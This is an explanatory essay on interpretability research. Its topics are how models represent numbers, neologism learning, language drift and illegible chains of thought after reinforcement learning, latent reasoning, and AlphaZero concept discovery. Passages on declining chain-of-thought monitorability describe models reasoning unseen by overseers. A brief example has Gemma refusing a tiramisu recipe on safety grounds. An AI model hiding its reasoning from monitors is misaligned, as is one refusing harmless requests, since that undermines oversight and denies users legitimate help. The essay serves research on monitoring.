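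To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers ran it on a sum with a different first number and inserted the helix for the original number. At the best layer, this raised the score of the original answer by 7.2 points, while inserting the complete original activation raised it by 8.3. A control using the same number of dimensions, those along which the activations varied most, raised it by 6.1. A helix for the sum a + b also fitted the activations well at the position where GPT-J gives its answer.

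Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, so it is still a hypothesis that the models use the trigonometric rules. They also cite a rival account in which models rely on many separate rules of thumb. The helix did less well on some other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, where it scored 5.2 points against 6.7 for the control, so the models probably represent more about numbers than the helix captures.

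If Claude represents numbers in a similar way, exchanging the vectors for two number tokens could leave many of the angles unchanged. This might help explain why swaps between number words usually failed in the J-lens experiments. Intermediate results sometimes appear as words, though. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens's top-ranked token was 21, then 42 and finally 49 as the calculation moved up through the layers. These rankings show the result of each step but not whether the model got it by rotation.

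### When nobody knows what to vary

There is no token for a stretch of Haiku's counting curve or an angle on GPT-J's circles. The researchers understood these representations by choosing a quantity, making inputs with many different values of it, and observing how the activations changed. They still relied on text, but mostly for properties they could measure, such as the number of characters in a line, which anyone can count regardless of the line's meaning.

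This approach depends on choosing the right quantity, which was hard even for line breaks. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to find the mechanism without features and made little progress. They didn't know to separate the current count from the line width, they didn't expect the model to store the width only at newlines, and they were looking for straight lines. They eventually used features to find the right quantities, although they had to vary the line width before they could tell what the features did.

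Knowing the quantity may not be enough if one puts its values in the wrong order. Networks can also learn to multiply on a clock, and earlier researchers found that the result looked much messier than addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock (2026)* showed that they had analyzed it with a tool suited to addition. On a clock with 7 hours, every number except 0 is a power of 3:

| Power of 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
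|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

To multiply 2 by 6 modulo 7, we can write them as powers of 3 and add the exponents, 2 and 3. This gives 5, and the fifth power of 3 is 5 modulo 7. (Multiplying directly gives the same answer, since 12 − 7 = 5.) So if we arrange the numbers around a circle in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, multiplication becomes rotation too. In the usual order, the same network looks disordered. Mathematicians already had the concept that made it readable, the discrete logarithm.

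A more general solution would be to find the curves first and then ask what they represent. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) tried this with Llama 3.1 8B in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* SAEs usually broke the model's curves into many pieces. Most SAEs represented calendar years, for example, with some features for the last digit and others for the decade. A last-digit feature might respond to 1957, 1967 and 1977, and its top examples would make it look like a feature for "years ending in 7" when it is one piece of a larger representation of time.

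To put the pieces back together, the researchers looked at which features were active at the same time. They fitted a model from physics in which the probability of a pattern of active features is proportional to

exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i)

Here s_i is 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it isn't, and h_i accounts for how often it is active. J_ij is positive when two features tend to be active together and negative when they exclude each other. Either sign can mean that the features belong to the same curve, since features for the same stretch of a curve are active together and features for different stretches aren't. Comparing the features' directions worked much less well.

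This method recovered groups for temperature, color and political bias without anyone specifying them in advance. It also found a group the researchers hadn't known about, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise a measurement is in scientific text. They regard the method as a workaround because many features respond to more than one thing, which blurs the groups.

The new group was also fairly easy to name, because scientists have discussed measurement error for centuries. If a curve tracked something that people had never thought to measure, researchers could still move activations along it and see how the output changed. They might then predict what the model would do without recognizing what the curve represented, and they would need a new word for it.

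## New words for a model's concepts

People coin words for things they often need to mention. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose doing the same for AI. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, so that some concepts belong to only one of them, and they expect that even concepts that look shared would differ. They therefore treat interpretability as a communication problem in which people and machines each need words for the other's concepts.

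A useful word must be neither too detailed nor too general. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one person's table would have little use, while "thing" covers so much that a listener learns almost nothing from it. Hewitt and colleagues compare the first to a complete mechanistic account of a network, and the second to tests of its outputs alone.

They also think new words would reduce confirmation bias. OpenAI researchers found a unit whose activity roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". If the unit had a made-up name, people would be less likely to assume it matched their own idea of sentiment.

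The paper assumes, without testing it, that models' concepts differ from human ones. One of its examples is a move in the board game Go that surprised experts when the program AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol in 2016, but that move could also have come from calculating further ahead with familiar concepts. The evidence from language models is mixed. Swapping the representations of countries inside Claude changed its answers much as the ordinary meanings would predict, but swapping those of number words usually failed. Claude 3.5 Haiku counts using a curve, which is nothing like counting letters one by one, yet a few English sentences can describe it.

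That last case suggests the objection that we can describe any new concept with a longer phrase made of existing words. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible, but reply that long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine. Without the word "house", we would have to explain the idea every time, and we couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good reason to coin words, but it supports a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title, because anyone who can follow the long description can already understand the concept.

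But a word can sometimes help a model more than a definition. In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) gave several open models three examples of an operation on pairs of bits, plus either its name or a description. For XOR, which gives 1 when the two bits differ, the name helped much more than the description. For XNOR, which gives 1 when they match, neither helped. "XOR" is about 15 times as common as "XNOR" in recent text, so the models had probably learned how to use it from many examples. A newly coined word has no such examples, so someone has to supply them.

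### Training a single embedding

Neologism learning gives a model a new word for a concept by adding one token to the vocabulary and one row to the embedding table. Researchers put the new word into prompts, usually in a sentence such as "Give me a ~short answer", and pair each prompt with an answer that shows the concept and one that doesn't. Training adjusts only the new row, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

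The usual loss has two parts:

loss = −log σ(β(a − r)) − log σ(βa)

Here a is how much training has raised the log-probability of the desired answer, and r is the same quantity for the other answer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. At the start, a and r are both 0 and the loss is 1.39. If β is 0.2 and training raises a to 10 and lowers r to −5, the loss falls to 0.05 + 0.13 = 0.18. The second term keeps training from succeeding merely by making the other answer less likely.

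The position paper reports a test of this on Google's Gemma. After each test question, the researchers added a request for an answer of 400 to 600 words or 600 to 1,000 words. When the request began with "Ensure", none of Gemma's answers were the requested length. When the researchers replaced "Ensure" with a trained word, many more answers were the right length.

Another word stood for diversity. The researchers tested it by asking Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. Without it, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses it had about a 20% chance of finding the right number. Random guessing would reach 69% after ten guesses, since 1 − (8/9)¹⁰ = 0.69. With the new word in the prompt, Gemma's guesses varied much more and its chances rose sharply.

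Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method more thoroughly on Gemma 3 4B. They trained each word on 2,100 examples and measured how much of the gap it closed between the model's ordinary answers and the training examples:

gap closed = (score with the word − ordinary score) / (training score − ordinary score)

A judge model scored ordinary answers 1.6 out of 10 for flattery and the training examples 8.5. With the new word, answers scored about 8.7, closing 103% of the gap. A word for wrong answers also closed 103% of its gap.

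They then took five concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models. For the concept of islands, a question about getting promoted might receive an answer about being cut off from the mainland. Answers were scored from 0 to 2 on a scale that also covers fluency and relevance. Answers without the new words or an English description of the concept scored at most 0.4. The new words raised scores to between 1.54 and 1.91, which was no better overall than the 1.72 to 1.92 for prompts that described the concept in English.

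Other comparisons with plain English instructions gave mixed results. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, trained two new words for Mistral 7B. For short answers, the new word closed 95.5% of the gap and an English instruction closed 94.8%. For answers suited to children, the new word closed 69.2% and the instruction closed 85.7%. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) reports that trained tokens worked better than instructions, and that using both worked better still.

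The evidence that new words combine like ordinary ones is also mixed. When Park and colleagues used both of their words in one prompt, the answers were short, but the word for child-friendliness closed only 23.4% of its gap. Berthon and colleagues had more success with two forms of argument, modus ponens and the statistical syllogism. They trained a group of 20 new tokens for each, and a small Llama model could then use both forms in one text without training on the combination.

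### Asking the model what a word means

A model can often generate some description of its new word, even though the training examples contain no definitions. Hewitt and colleagues call this self-verbalization. For example, Gemma's output described the word for wrong answers as standing for incomplete or incoherent replies, "like a digital shrug".

Such a description could be made up, as could the descriptions of activations that natural language autoencoders produce. To check it, the researchers replaced the new word in a prompt with the description and measured whether the model behaved the same way. This method, called plug-in evaluation, is like Quine's test of a translation because it depends on whether the words work in practice.

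They tested single-word synonyms and longer descriptions. For the longer ones, Gemma answered twelve questions about each word, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, condensed the answers into one instruction. These are the shares of the gap closed for five of the seven concepts:

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
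| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |

The 127% reveals a weakness of the test. The training examples came from a model told to give factually wrong or otherwise flawed answers, but the description specifies random words, misspellings and unfinished sentences. A judge would mark "purple" as a wrong answer to almost any question, so the description can score higher than the new word even though it describes a different kind of wrong answer.

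Averages can hide differences too. In *Concept Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2026) trained a word on 20 paragraphs defining hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up. They told Llama 3.1 8B not to generate whatever the word stood for, then asked it 1,000 factual questions. It made up 21.9% of its answers, compared with 21.6% when the prompt contained the definitions themselves and 28.7% with no such instruction. Despite their similar rates, the first two prompts often led to different outcomes on the same question. Both reduced hallucinations mainly by making the model decline to answer more often, so it also gave fewer correct answers.

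Many of the synonyms seem to reflect the existing word whose embedding was used as the starting point for training. Hewitt and colleagues started the new word for wrong answers from the embedding of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "small", "tiny", "little" and "mini". The word for frequent use of "like" also started from "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single" itself. The word for short answers started from "accurate", and its synonyms were "exact", "precise" and "accurate". Training may have changed these embeddings enough to alter the model's answers without removing the original meaning, and the synonyms may reflect what was left of it.

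Park and colleagues found that Mistral sometimes made up words. When asked about the word for child-friendly answers, it produced "Poornessily", defined as making things simple and easy to understand. The researchers suspect this was a failed attempt at the new word, since the training answers never contained it.

### "Give me a lack answer"

In an early, informal experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for single-sentence answers and prompted Gemma for ten synonyms. Gemma's output described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and the list included "lack", which turned out to be more interesting than it looked. According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post on the work, they at first took the output for a negative result.

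Then they added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions. Gemma's answers shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closes 65% of the gap to the training examples. Asked for a tiramisu recipe, it listed three ingredients and then wrote "Repeat." Gemma was less terse when they asked in plain English for a single-sentence answer, so in that respect "lack" described the new word better than the phrase they had used to define it.

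The effect carried over to Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Both models come from Google, so this is weaker evidence of a general pattern than a result from an unrelated model would be.

Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because they affect a model like the new word but people see no connection between the two. Perhaps any odd noun in that sentence would make a model terse. Some of Gemma's other suggestions count against this, since asking for a "record" answer left the average at 42.8 sentences, while a "statement" answer reduced it to 7. But the researchers didn't report a test with random nouns, which would show how unusual "lack" is. With hindsight, people might also see how a word for absence could suggest leaving things out.

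The result matters for every method that reads tokens at face value, because a familiar word may affect the model in ways its dictionary meaning doesn't suggest. If a vocabulary projection gave "lack" in the middle of a model's reply, an interpreter would probably look for something missing or in short supply rather than count sentences. Labels based on the tokens a feature promotes and written descriptions of activations have the same problem.

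The experiment doesn't show how often this happens. It used "lack" as an input, in a sentence nobody would normally write, whereas the logit lens and the Jacobian lens use the directions that lead a model to output a word. Those directions may have more ordinary meanings. For example, swapping "spider" for "ant" inside Claude had the effect an English speaker would expect. Without a test like this, researchers can only assume that a token has its ordinary meaning.

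### Who chose the examples

Most of these new words stand for concepts that people already had. To make the flattery examples, Hewitt and colleagues told a model to flatter the user as much as possible. Other instructions were to answer concisely or to use "like" often. The experiments show that a model can attach such concepts to a new word, but they don't uncover any concept that was missing from English.

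Two of the words came closer. For one of them, the position paper describes training Gemma to favor the answers it had rated highest over those it had rated lowest. When asked for an answer that was "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma gave answers that it rated 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when asked for the opposite. In one example, when asked for the opposite, it refused to give a tiramisu recipe on safety grounds. This fits the paper's observation that Gemma often gave refusals its lowest ratings.

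The other word stood for answers to which Gemini assigned a higher probability than to a reference answer. This definition is exact but gives a reader little idea of what such answers are like. Prompts with the trained word produced them 67% of the time, compared with 28% for prompts with five examples instead. So a word can help control a model before anyone has worked out what the answers have in common.

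Researchers have also tried to define a word from a vector inside a model. They had Qwen2.5-7B write evil and normal answers to the same questions, then subtracted the average activations for the normal answers from those for the evil ones to get an "evil" vector. They added this vector to the model's activations while it wrote, and trained a new word on that text. The model described the word mainly as a kind of existential dread, and secondarily as evil.

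This led to a test that didn't depend on the description. When the researchers asked for answers full of dread but not evil, the activations lined up with the "evil" vector about as well as those for the steered answers had. A judge rated the dread-filled answers only 19 out of 100 for evil, compared with 93 for the steered ones. The vector's name was misleading, or at least incomplete. "Dread" would be incomplete too, because answers that were evil without dread lined up almost as well. The researchers also trained the word on text that the vector had helped produce, not on the vector itself, so it may reflect side effects of the steering.

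Even with clear examples, a model may not be able to explain its new word. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) trained words for harmful behaviors to help keep those behaviors out of a model's normal answers. In a pilot study on two small Qwen models, they tested whether the models could recognize the concept in new answers and judge pairs of answers consistently. Words trained with the "Give me a … answer" format failed these tests in 11 of 12 cases. Training on direct questions, such as whether an answer contained the concept, worked much better.

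They then used direct questions to train a word for reckless advice about extreme sports in three larger models. All three could reliably recognize the concept, but they were much worse at describing it. When the researchers asked 90 times what the word meant, Qwen's most common answer was "imbalance", and "risky" and "careless" appeared only a few times. Gemma most often answered "understand". OLMo answered "entity" or "object", which are close in meaning to "thing", the word from which training had started.

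## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and reasoning that departs from ordinary language

Gemma's response to "lack" came from a prompt that nobody would normally write. Training may also lead models to use words unusually in ordinary use. A language model first learns to predict human text, so it has to use words roughly as people do. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training makes successful attempts more likely. These models usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. If the reward depends only on the answer, it doesn't favor readable reasoning.

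### Rewarding the answer and ignoring the reasoning

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Developers usually prepare a model for reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate worked solutions. DeepSeek skipped this step for the first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. It used a short template to instruct the model to reason first and then answer, with each part between its own tags. The reward gave equal weight to answering correctly and using the tags.

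R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each question, and training compared the reward r for each attempt with the rewards for the whole group:

A = (r − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Training makes an attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose there are four attempts and only one is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. (The tags don't affect A if all four attempts use them.) The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is 1.73 for the correct attempt and −0.58 for the others. A applies to the whole attempt, including the reasoning. If the correct attempt switched to Chinese mid-sentence, training makes that switch more likely too, whether or not it helped.

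A penalty discouraged the model from moving far from a reference copy of itself. But DeepSeek gave this penalty a very small weight and replaced the reference copy with the latest version every 400 steps, so the model's language could still change a lot over the 10,400 steps of training.

During reinforcement learning, R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition for high school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common in its reasoning, and "wait" seems to have kept its usual meaning. In one algebra problem, the model wrote "wait" several times, added "That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back over its steps. Its reasoning remained intelligible but was often hard to read, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek attributes the mixing to the text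 used in the model's earlier training, which was mainly in those two languages.

### The cost of keeping R1 in one language

DeepSeek made its second model, R1, more readable. It began with supervised fine-tuning on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), some of them were R1-Zero's own chains of thought, which human annotators had corrected. During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek also added a language-consistency reward:

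reward = words in the target language / all words

An English chain of 200 words, 20 of them Chinese, would receive 0.9.

DeepSeek measured the effect by training a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model with and without this reward. Without it, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. The reward kept the mixing under control, left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores. Switching languages therefore probably did not help the model much with mathematics, though it may have helped a little with code.

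The reward checks only which language each word belongs to, so a chain of English words used in senses that nobody else uses would still receive a perfect 1. R1's readable style is also partly DeepSeek's choice, because the company asked for short paragraphs and a conversational tone when it prepared training examples. A "hmm" in R1's reasoning is therefore weak evidence of hesitation. It may reflect that request, just as "Final token" in an autoencoder's description reflected the instructions behind its practice summaries.

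### "Ear illusions"

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, published passages from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model that used English words in unusual ways. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reprints a similar passage from the nonprofit METR's evaluation of GPT-5, a later OpenAI model. The passage includes the fragments "But forging above" and "Ear illusions", then continues with "Now final code steps". The last phrase is easy to understand, but the ordinary meanings of "ear" and "illusions" don't explain what "ear illusions" means in what seems to be a programming task.

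Sullivan and Koller also summarize a 2025 paper by Jose, *Reasoning models sometimes output illegible chains of thought*. Jose found illegible passages inside otherwise valid reasoning from frontier models. Removing these passages made the models perform considerably worse, which suggests the passages were useful.

Removing illegible passages can also do harm for other reasons. Every token gives a model another round of computation, whatever its content, so a shorter chain leaves less computation before the answer. A chain with pieces missing may also be unlike anything the model would write. Replacing each illegible passage with unrelated text of the same length would help distinguish these explanations.

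### Shorthand, residue or accident

Such passages may be shorthand, as some of the odd language that models write certainly is. Sullivan and Koller give an example in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. They also cite an experiment in which researchers prompted models to compress text until people couldn't read it, yet models could still use it nearly as well as before. But that result doesn't show that "ear illusions" stands for anything.

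The passages could also be useless. Training reinforces whole attempts, so it can reinforce a meaningless phrase that happens to appear in a correct one. Over many problems, the phrase should appear about as often in wrong attempts, so the effects should mostly cancel, though chance could still establish a few odd habits. DeepSeek's experiment fits this explanation fairly well for mathematics, where removing the language mixing barely reduced performance.

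Sullivan and Koller favor a third explanation, in which strange language is a side effect of learning to solve new kinds of problems. Supervised fine-tuning limits how far a model's language can drift, because the model imitates a fixed set of texts. They prove that reinforcement learning on answers alone has no such limit. To see when drift happens, they trained three small models on grade-school mathematics problems with both methods, five times each.

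They measured legibility by cutting off each chain of thought at ten different points and showing the pieces to three other models, without the question. The more often these models predicted the answer the chain was leading to, the more legible the chain. In a second test, they showed the pieces to the other models from the same kind of training. In the last two columns below, a negative number means that reinforcement learning produced less legible chains than fine-tuning did.

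| Model | Accuracy before reinforcement learning | Accuracy after | Legibility to other kinds of models | Legibility to models with the same training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8% | 23% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 3% | 12% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61% | 79% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

Qwen could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after giving its answer. Llama and Gemma had to learn something new, and their language drifted. The last column suggests that each run drifted in its own direction rather than toward one efficient shorthand. However, a chain in which every sentence was clear would still score poorly on the test if it gave no hint of its answer until the end.

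The paper's most pessimistic claim is that developers can't limit drift without also limiting a model's performance. The proof shows less about readability than this suggests, because it measures drift in the answer as well as the reasoning. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (also used to train the tuned lens) between human text and the model's. Suppose people solve a problem correctly 90% of the time. A model that never writes a wrong solution assigns zero probability to the other 10% of human solutions, so its drift is infinite even if it reasons in plain English. Sullivan and Koller have not yet tested the claim in experiments.

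*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) is a little more hopeful. If the drift is random or comes from weak pressures, a small reward for looking like English might be enough to keep reasoning readable without making it less honest. But the paper knows of no method that would definitely keep reasoning in English without raising serious doubts about its honesty. (Natural language autoencoders had a similar problem, since some early runs produced garbled text even as their scores improved.)

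The three explanations are compatible. For example, a model could start using "illusions" by chance and then, through later training, come to rely on it as shorthand.

### Grading legibility

Researchers now measure legibility in several ways, mostly by using other models as readers. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to score legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) separately from coverage (whether the reasoning contains everything a person would need to reach the same output). *CLORE* (2026) averages three commercial models' estimates of the percentage of a reasoning chain that is illegible or irrelevant. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) gives part of a chain to a weaker model and checks whether that model can finish the problem.

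These methods can give different results. A long, repetitive chain may be easy to follow but score badly if irrelevant text counts against it. A weaker model might also successfully continue a chain that no person could read. Gemma's word "lack" also shortened Gemini's answers, which shows that two models can share a use of a word that people don't recognize. A model may therefore rate a text as legible even if people can't read it.

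Even text that people can read may mislead them about how a model reached its answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* argues that the chain of thought contains thinking that helps the model reach its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much each step mattered to the answer and tested whether the text alone revealed which steps were important. The text revealed them reasonably well when the answer was wrong, but hardly at all when it was right.

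### Reasoning in vectors

A model can also reason without writing any words. Normally, it selects a token and starts the next step from that token's embedding. In our three-word model, the state (2, 0.5) gave "cat" a probability of 0.47 and "dog" 0.43. If the model selects "cat" and uses the same directions for input and output, the next input is (1, 0). This input doesn't show that "dog" was almost as likely, although attention may recover some of that information from the earlier position.

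*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, a method that skips the selection. The model receives its last vector, here (2, 0.5), as the next input. This vector can represent several possible next steps, so the model can explore them at once instead of committing to one. Coconut did better than written reasoning on some logic problems that require a lot of searching.

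Human text still plays a part in the training. As *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) explains, Coconut starts from written reasoning steps and gradually replaces them with vectors. A related method, CODI, trains a model to match the internal states of another model that reasons in text. But once a vector no longer has to produce a word, its meaning can move away from that of the text it replaced. Applying the unembedding to the vector still gives a list of tokens, but the list may not mean anything.

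SoftThinking, another method that *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* describes, stays closer to words. It feeds back an average of the token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. For our example, this is

0.47 × (1, 0) + 0.43 × (0.8, 0.6) + 0.10 × (0, 1) ≈ (0.81, 0.36)

An interpreter can read this input as a mixture of 47% "cat", 43% "dog" and 10% "seven", but this reading doesn't show what the model does with the mixture.

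In 2026, open research on these methods still used small models. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), for example, studied Coconut and CODI in GPT-2 and in models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters.

### Leaving the steps unwritten

Ordinary language models also compute in vectors between tokens, and they can now do much more this way. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which tracks how easily people or other models can catch an AI system doing something undesirable. Many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

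One of AISI's tests had models solve mathematics problems without writing out their working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The best earlier model in the test had reached about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a broader set of tasks and gave a rough estimate of 15 to 40 minutes. The same group had earlier predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

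OpenAI's documentation for its new Astra model, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, also reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models do better without written reasoning when they are better at predicting text to begin with, and that some changes in architecture also help. Reinforcement learning could instead make models better at controlling what they write in their reasoning.

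Reinforcement learning can therefore make human text a less reliable guide to what a model represents, even when the model's language stays normal. A chain of thought can be fully legible and still leave out most of the model's reasoning, which Emmons and colleagues call low coverage. An interpreter then has to look for the missing steps in the activations, where researchers used the Jacobian lens to find "spider" as a model processed a question that didn't mention one.

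## AlphaZero: teaching grandmasters concepts learned without human games

DeepSeek's models had learned from human text before their reinforcement learning began. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, learned chess without seeing any human games or writing about them. Its developers gave it the rules, and it improved by playing against itself.

People and AlphaZero still share the board, the rules and the aim of winning. These are much less of a guide to what a model represents than text is. Any chess player can read AlphaZero's moves, but AlphaZero doesn't explain why it chose them.

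AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network computes a probability for each possible move and an estimate of how the game will end. The search uses these numbers to choose which continuations to explore, building a tree of moves and replies. When the search ends, AlphaZero plays the move that looks best.

### Human concepts in a program that never met a human

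In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the trained network's activations. They also tracked what the network learned during training. According to The Decoder's *AlphaZero learns human concepts*, it learned the values of the pieces first, then picked up a lot of basic opening knowledge in a short time and refined its openings over hundreds of thousands of further training steps.

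A successful prediction shows that the activations contain the information, but not that AlphaZero uses it as a human player would. A linear formula also predicted Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count almost perfectly, although the model stored the count along a curve. Still, if AlphaZero represented chess in a way that had nothing in common with ours, these predictions should have failed.

### Comparing good plans with worse ones

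That study looked for concepts people already had. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that were new to people and tried to teach them to grandmasters. A preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, appeared in 2023.

Schut et al. define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps whoever learns it with some task and contains nothing irrelevant. The idea of a beak is a concept because someone who has grasped it can find the beak on an unfamiliar bird. They also assume that AlphaZero represents each concept as a direction in activation space, and acknowledge that they may miss concepts represented in a more complicated way.

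To find advanced ideas, the researchers went through AlphaZero's games and kept the positions where two versions of the program preferred different moves. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for chess, so the stronger one would score about 61% against the weaker. The different choices probably reflected something AlphaZero had learned late in training.

For each position, the search tree contains the line of play that AlphaZero prefers and weaker lines that it also explored. If a concept motivates the preferred line, it should be more strongly present there. So the researchers looked for a vector v that satisfies

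v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ after every move

where z⁺ is the activation at some point in the preferred line and z⁻ is the activation at the same point in a weaker one. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality. Of all the vectors that fit, they chose the one with the smallest total size (adding up its numbers without their signs), which tends to make most of the numbers zero.

Suppose each activation has only three numbers:

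| | Preferred line | Weaker line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one move | (3, 1, 2) | (2, 1, 2.5) | (1, 0, −0.5) |
| After two moves | (5, 0, 1) | (3, 1, 1) | (2, −1, 0) |

A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition trivially, so we also require v to score the preferred line at least 1 point higher each time. Both (1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, −2) do this. We choose (1, 0, 0) because its total size is smaller (1 versus 3), and the first number becomes our candidate for a concept.

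The real vectors have thousands of numbers, so a vector could fit a few comparisons by accident or mix several ideas. To make this less likely, the researchers added comparisons with weaker lines that branch off at later moves.

They also had to choose which layers to search. They ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network and counted how many independent directions the activations spanned. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. In the layer that produces the move probabilities, the counts were 6,771 and 6,544. The counts for the raw positions were nearly equal (728 and 730), so the extra directions probably don't come from more varied positions. But AlphaZero's count in layer 19 is only about 5% higher, and an extra direction may not correspond to a concept.

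### Filtering out the useless and the familiar

The search produced a large number of vectors. Many represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them in two stages.

They first tested whether each vector could be taught. For each one, they collected prototypes, which are other positions where the same vector favors AlphaZero's preferred line. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, the latest one that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the test positions. They trained it to match the finished program's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, then tested it on the rest.

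For comparison, the researchers also trained the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but it improved much more with the prototypes. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it reached a level that would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps of self-play. However, training on prototypes also improved its performance on random positions more than training on random positions did, so the prototypes may have taught it chess in general, in addition to whatever they taught about one concept. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the vectors.

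The novelty filter compared the remaining vectors with human games. The researchers tried to rebuild each vector from a limited number of directions that are typical of human games, then from the same number of directions typical of AlphaZero's:

novelty = error with human directions − error with AlphaZero's directions

For example, take the concept vector (0.6, 0.8), and suppose the typical direction is (1, 0) in human games and (0, 1) in AlphaZero's. The human direction leaves out the 0.8 component and AlphaZero's leaves out the 0.6, so the novelty is the difference, 0.2. The researchers kept a vector only if AlphaZero's directions did better than the human ones for every number of directions they tried. This removed 27.1% of the vectors that remained after the first filter, so 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original vectors would survive both filters.

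"Novel" here means unusual in human games, as AlphaZero's network represents them. An idea could be novel in this sense even if grandmasters know it well but rarely play it, for instance because they can't calculate the consequences in time.

### Four grandmasters and 13 concepts

The four participants all rank in the top 0.004% of rated players. Their scores are anonymous, but *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, names the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

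Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, and no two had the same set. They first tried to solve four puzzles per concept, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers never gave them a name for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
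|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

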